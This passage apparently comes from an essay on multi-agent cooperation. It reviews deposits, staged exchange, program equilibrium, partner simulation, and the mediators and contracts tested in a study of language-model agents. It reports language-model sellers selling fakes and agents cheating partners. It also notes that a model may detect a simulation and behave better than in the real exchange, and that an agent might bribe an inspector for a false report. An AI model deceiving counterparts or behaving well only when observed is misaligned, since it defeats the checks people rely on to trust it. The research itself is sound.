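Deposits almost eliminated fakes in the first two cases but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits protect least when pressure reduces profit margins. But the platform set all prices, so news of a price war didn't change what sellers earned from a fake or a genuine item. The sellers were responding to the message itself, and the cause is hard to identify from five runs. The ratings-only figures are also far below the 45.8 in the main experiment, where sellers could not exchange messages, so they aren't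 evidence that pressure makes sellers less honest.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models may look harder for loopholes. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the study elsewhere gives 131.6 fakes per run for ratings-only markets. The direction of the effect is more credible because, according to Lei and colleagues, an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers also found that deposits reduced cheating.

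### Delivering and paying in steps

Deposits can be smaller if the agents never have much to gain by walking away. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studies how agents can trade without an enforcer. Staged exchange divides delivery and payment into steps so that neither side ever gains more by leaving than by finishing the deal.

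Suppose A agrees to translate sixteen documents for B at 3 points each. Each document costs A 2 points to produce and is worth 4 to B. If A delivers everything first, B can leave without paying the 48 points, and if B pays everything first, A can keep the 48 points and do no work.

At any moment, A has a reason to continue if the money still unpaid is at least what the remaining documents will cost it, and B has a reason to continue if those documents are worth at least the unpaid amount to B. With eight documents left, for example, the unpaid amount has to be between 16 and 32 points. The following schedule meets both conditions until the final delivery.

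| Step | B pays | A then delivers | Documents left | Value of the rest to B | Still unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The steps start large because the rest of the deal is still worth a lot to both agents, and they shrink as less of it remains. Each delivery can cover at most half of the remaining work, since a document is worth twice what it costs. (The agents are exactly indifferent at several points here. Slightly smaller steps would give both a definite reason to continue.)

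After step five, B owes 2 points and has nothing more to receive. If B has no other reason to pay, it leaves. A can foresee this and won't deliver the last document. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so B never makes the first payment.

Splitting the last document into pages makes the final debt smaller but can't reduce it to zero, because somebody always has to complete the last step. Something of value from outside the exchange has to secure that step. A deposit of 2 points from B is enough, as is a deposit of 1 point from each agent or a reputation that B would damage by not paying. That stake makes the whole 48-point exchange safe. If A delivered everything first, B would need a stake of 48 points.

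Staging suits translated documents because each one is useful without the others. But if A sells a database that B can't read without a key, B gets nothing useful until A delivers the key, so A can withhold it and demand more than the agreed price. Each extra stage also requires another inspection and another payment, which limits how finely the agents can divide the work.

Agents can also give up options in steps. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game-theoretic version of disarmament, in which two players take turns removing some of their own actions, and each waits for proof of the other's last step before taking the next. The steps should follow a schedule under which neither player can gain by stopping partway. Such a schedule doesn't always exist, and checking whether one does can take an impractical amount of computation. One always exists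 if players can also rule out particular ways of randomizing among their actions, which software might do by locking in one line of code at a time.

### Programs that read each other

A binding commitment to cooperate on day ten doesn't help A if B can then exploit A by defecting. A needs a commitment that depends on what B does. Software agents may be able to make one because other programs can read their code.

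Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to give away, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units. Neither values clean streets in the other's town. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its own streets while the other gives to climate charities, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would clean their own streets.

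Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) changes what the players choose. Each submits a computer program, and the programs read each other's code before they pick a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, both cooperate. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1 point when it could have had 3. So neither can gain by switching, and no future rounds are necessary. (Several earlier writers had described the same trick.)

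This program is too fragile for most uses, because two companies are unlikely to write identical code, and one extra space would turn cooperation into defection. Trying to predict the other program by running it also fails if both programs do it, because A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and neither would ever finish.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that avoids both problems. It has a 1% chance of cooperating without looking at its partner. Otherwise it simulates the partner and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, but each level has a 1% chance of stopping the chain. After about a hundred levels on average, one of them cooperates without simulating, and every level above copies that move. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 points 1% of the time and 1 point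 otherwise, for an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for submitting Oesterheld's program. The partner's code doesn't have to match as long as it behaves cooperatively.

Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that their partner will. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that in all these cases the people who choose the programs do the strategic reasoning, and that the theory doesn't explain how an agent could learn to act this way by itself.

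A language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which many developers keep secret, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the agent will do on day ten. Running a copy of the agent may be more practical than reading those numbers.

### Paying to simulate a partner

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed this possibility in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). In their model, one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move before choosing its own.

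In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, simulation alone doesn't help, because defecting earns A more whatever A learns about B's move on day ten. It helps when A would rather cooperate with a trustworthy partner than defect, and only needs to know whether B is trustworthy.

Suppose that on the last day A can either refuse to deal, which gives each agent 1 point, or send its batch first and trust B to respond. If B sends real work, both get 3 points. If B sends junk, B gets 5 and A gets 0. Without simulation, B would send junk, so A refuses to deal. Now suppose A gives up 0.1 points to simulate B and deals only if the simulation shows that B will send real work.

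If B never cheated, A would stop simulating, and B would then cheat. If A always simulated, B would never cheat, and A would again stop simulating. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. Let y be the chance that B cheats. Trusting B without simulating is worth 3(1 − y) to A, and simulating is worth 3(1 − y) + y − 0.1. These are equal when y is 0.1. If A simulates with probability s, B gets 3 points by being honest and an average of 5(1 − s) + s by cheating. These are equal when s is one half.

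So A checks half the time and B cheats one time in ten. On average, A gets 2.7 points and B gets 3, compared with 1 each if they refuse to deal. If simulation took fewer resources, B would cheat even less often. Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can improve the outcome for both players when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, but they also found games in which it leaves both worse off.

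The example assumes that the simulation predicts B's actual choice, including the result of any random draw. A language model that samples its answers may choose differently each time. It may also detect that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would in the real exchange. Its owner may also give it different instructions when the real exchange begins.

### Contracts and mediators compared

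Agents that can't inspect each other can still rely on an institution they both trust. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such institutions against repeated play and reputation.

The first institution is a mediator, a program with a published plan that can move on an agent's behalf. In the ten-day trade, a mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate day ten to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is what A would have done itself. So delegating is never worse for A than defecting directly.

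The second is a contract that transfers points between agents based on their actions. Suppose an agent that defects must give its partner 3 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while cooperating with one earns 3. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3, while mutual defection still earns 1 because the transfers cancel. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The contract works like a deposit that goes to the victim, and it is safe if it covers every day.

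The researchers tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, with every combination of partners where the design allowed it. For mediators and contracts, each agent first wrote a proposal, and the players then voted on which to use.

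The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma only | All four games, after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.41 | – |
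| Reputation, with records of past partners | 0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common. This selection removes what little cooperation there was without a mechanism, but with contracts, mediators or repeated play it mostly removes the models that failed to cooperate when cooperating would have earned them more.

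Contracts and mediators also have an advantage over repeated play that the scores don't reflect. They worked in games played only once, and a single game is strategically the same as a last round. Repeated play depended on an uncertain end, with the prompts giving an 80% chance of another round after each one. Nothing in the result suggests that its score of 0.59 would hold with a known final date.

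Agents were fairly good at writing their own rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as any other move, whatever the partner did. In most games and under both institutions, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. A single good proposal was usually enough, so one capable agent could help the rest.

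The weaker models had more trouble, and GPT-4o, the model used in TruthMarketTwin, did worst overall. It sometimes identified the best move but then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable. GPT-4o and the Qwen3 model also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts.

An agent can also lose by signing a bad contract. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.64, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation brings. The total was high, but some of it went from one agent to another. (Claude's result varied widely between the three repetitions.)

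Tewolde and colleagues assumed perfect enforcement, so every payment arrived and every mediator followed its published plan. Their scores therefore measure how well language models can design and use these institutions, but not whether anyone could run them reliably.

### The enforcer's own last day

All of these designs rely on someone or some machine that still does its job when A and B no longer have a reason to cooperate.

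| Design | What has to be verified | Who has to act at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit | Whether the last delivery was real work | The holder of the deposit |
| Staged exchange | Each piece as it arrives | The holder of the small final stake |
| Program that reads its partner | That the code on display is the code that runs | The operator of the computer |
| Mediator | That it follows its published plan | The mediator |
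| Contract with payments | What each agent did | Whoever collects the payments |

Timing matters even with an honest enforcer. If the platform returns the deposits at noon on day ten, before it has inspected the last batches, the deposits deter nobody. If B's owner can replace B's program after A has read it, A can't rely on what it read.

The enforcer may also have reasons to cheat. Suppose a platform holds deposits of 4 points from each of 200 agents and earns 20 points a day in fees. It could close one night and keep the 800 points. If p is the chance that it will still be in business the next day, its expected future fees are 20p/(1 − p), which exceed 800 only if p is above about 97.6%. On its last day, a platform with a known closing date has no future fees to lose, so it gains by keeping the deposits. Customers who foresee this will withdraw their deposits before then, so the fees will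 stop earlier, which gives the platform a reason to cheat earlier too. The same reasoning applies to each day before that.

An enforcer therefore needs to outlast the agents it serves, or to have something of its own at stake. A court has no planned closing date and can hold a platform's owners liable after the platform has closed. Several custodians with different closing dates could each hold part of a deposit, which limits what any one of them can take. Returning all deposits well before a planned closure removes the temptation to take them, but contracts still running when the deposits are returned then need another custodian.

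Software that releases deposits by a fixed rule can't keep them, provided nobody can alter the software. But it can't judge the quality of a translation, so it has to rely on an inspector's report. An agent that stands to lose a deposit of 4 points would pay the inspector up to 4 points for a false report, and an inspector on its own last day has no future fees to lose by accepting the bribe.
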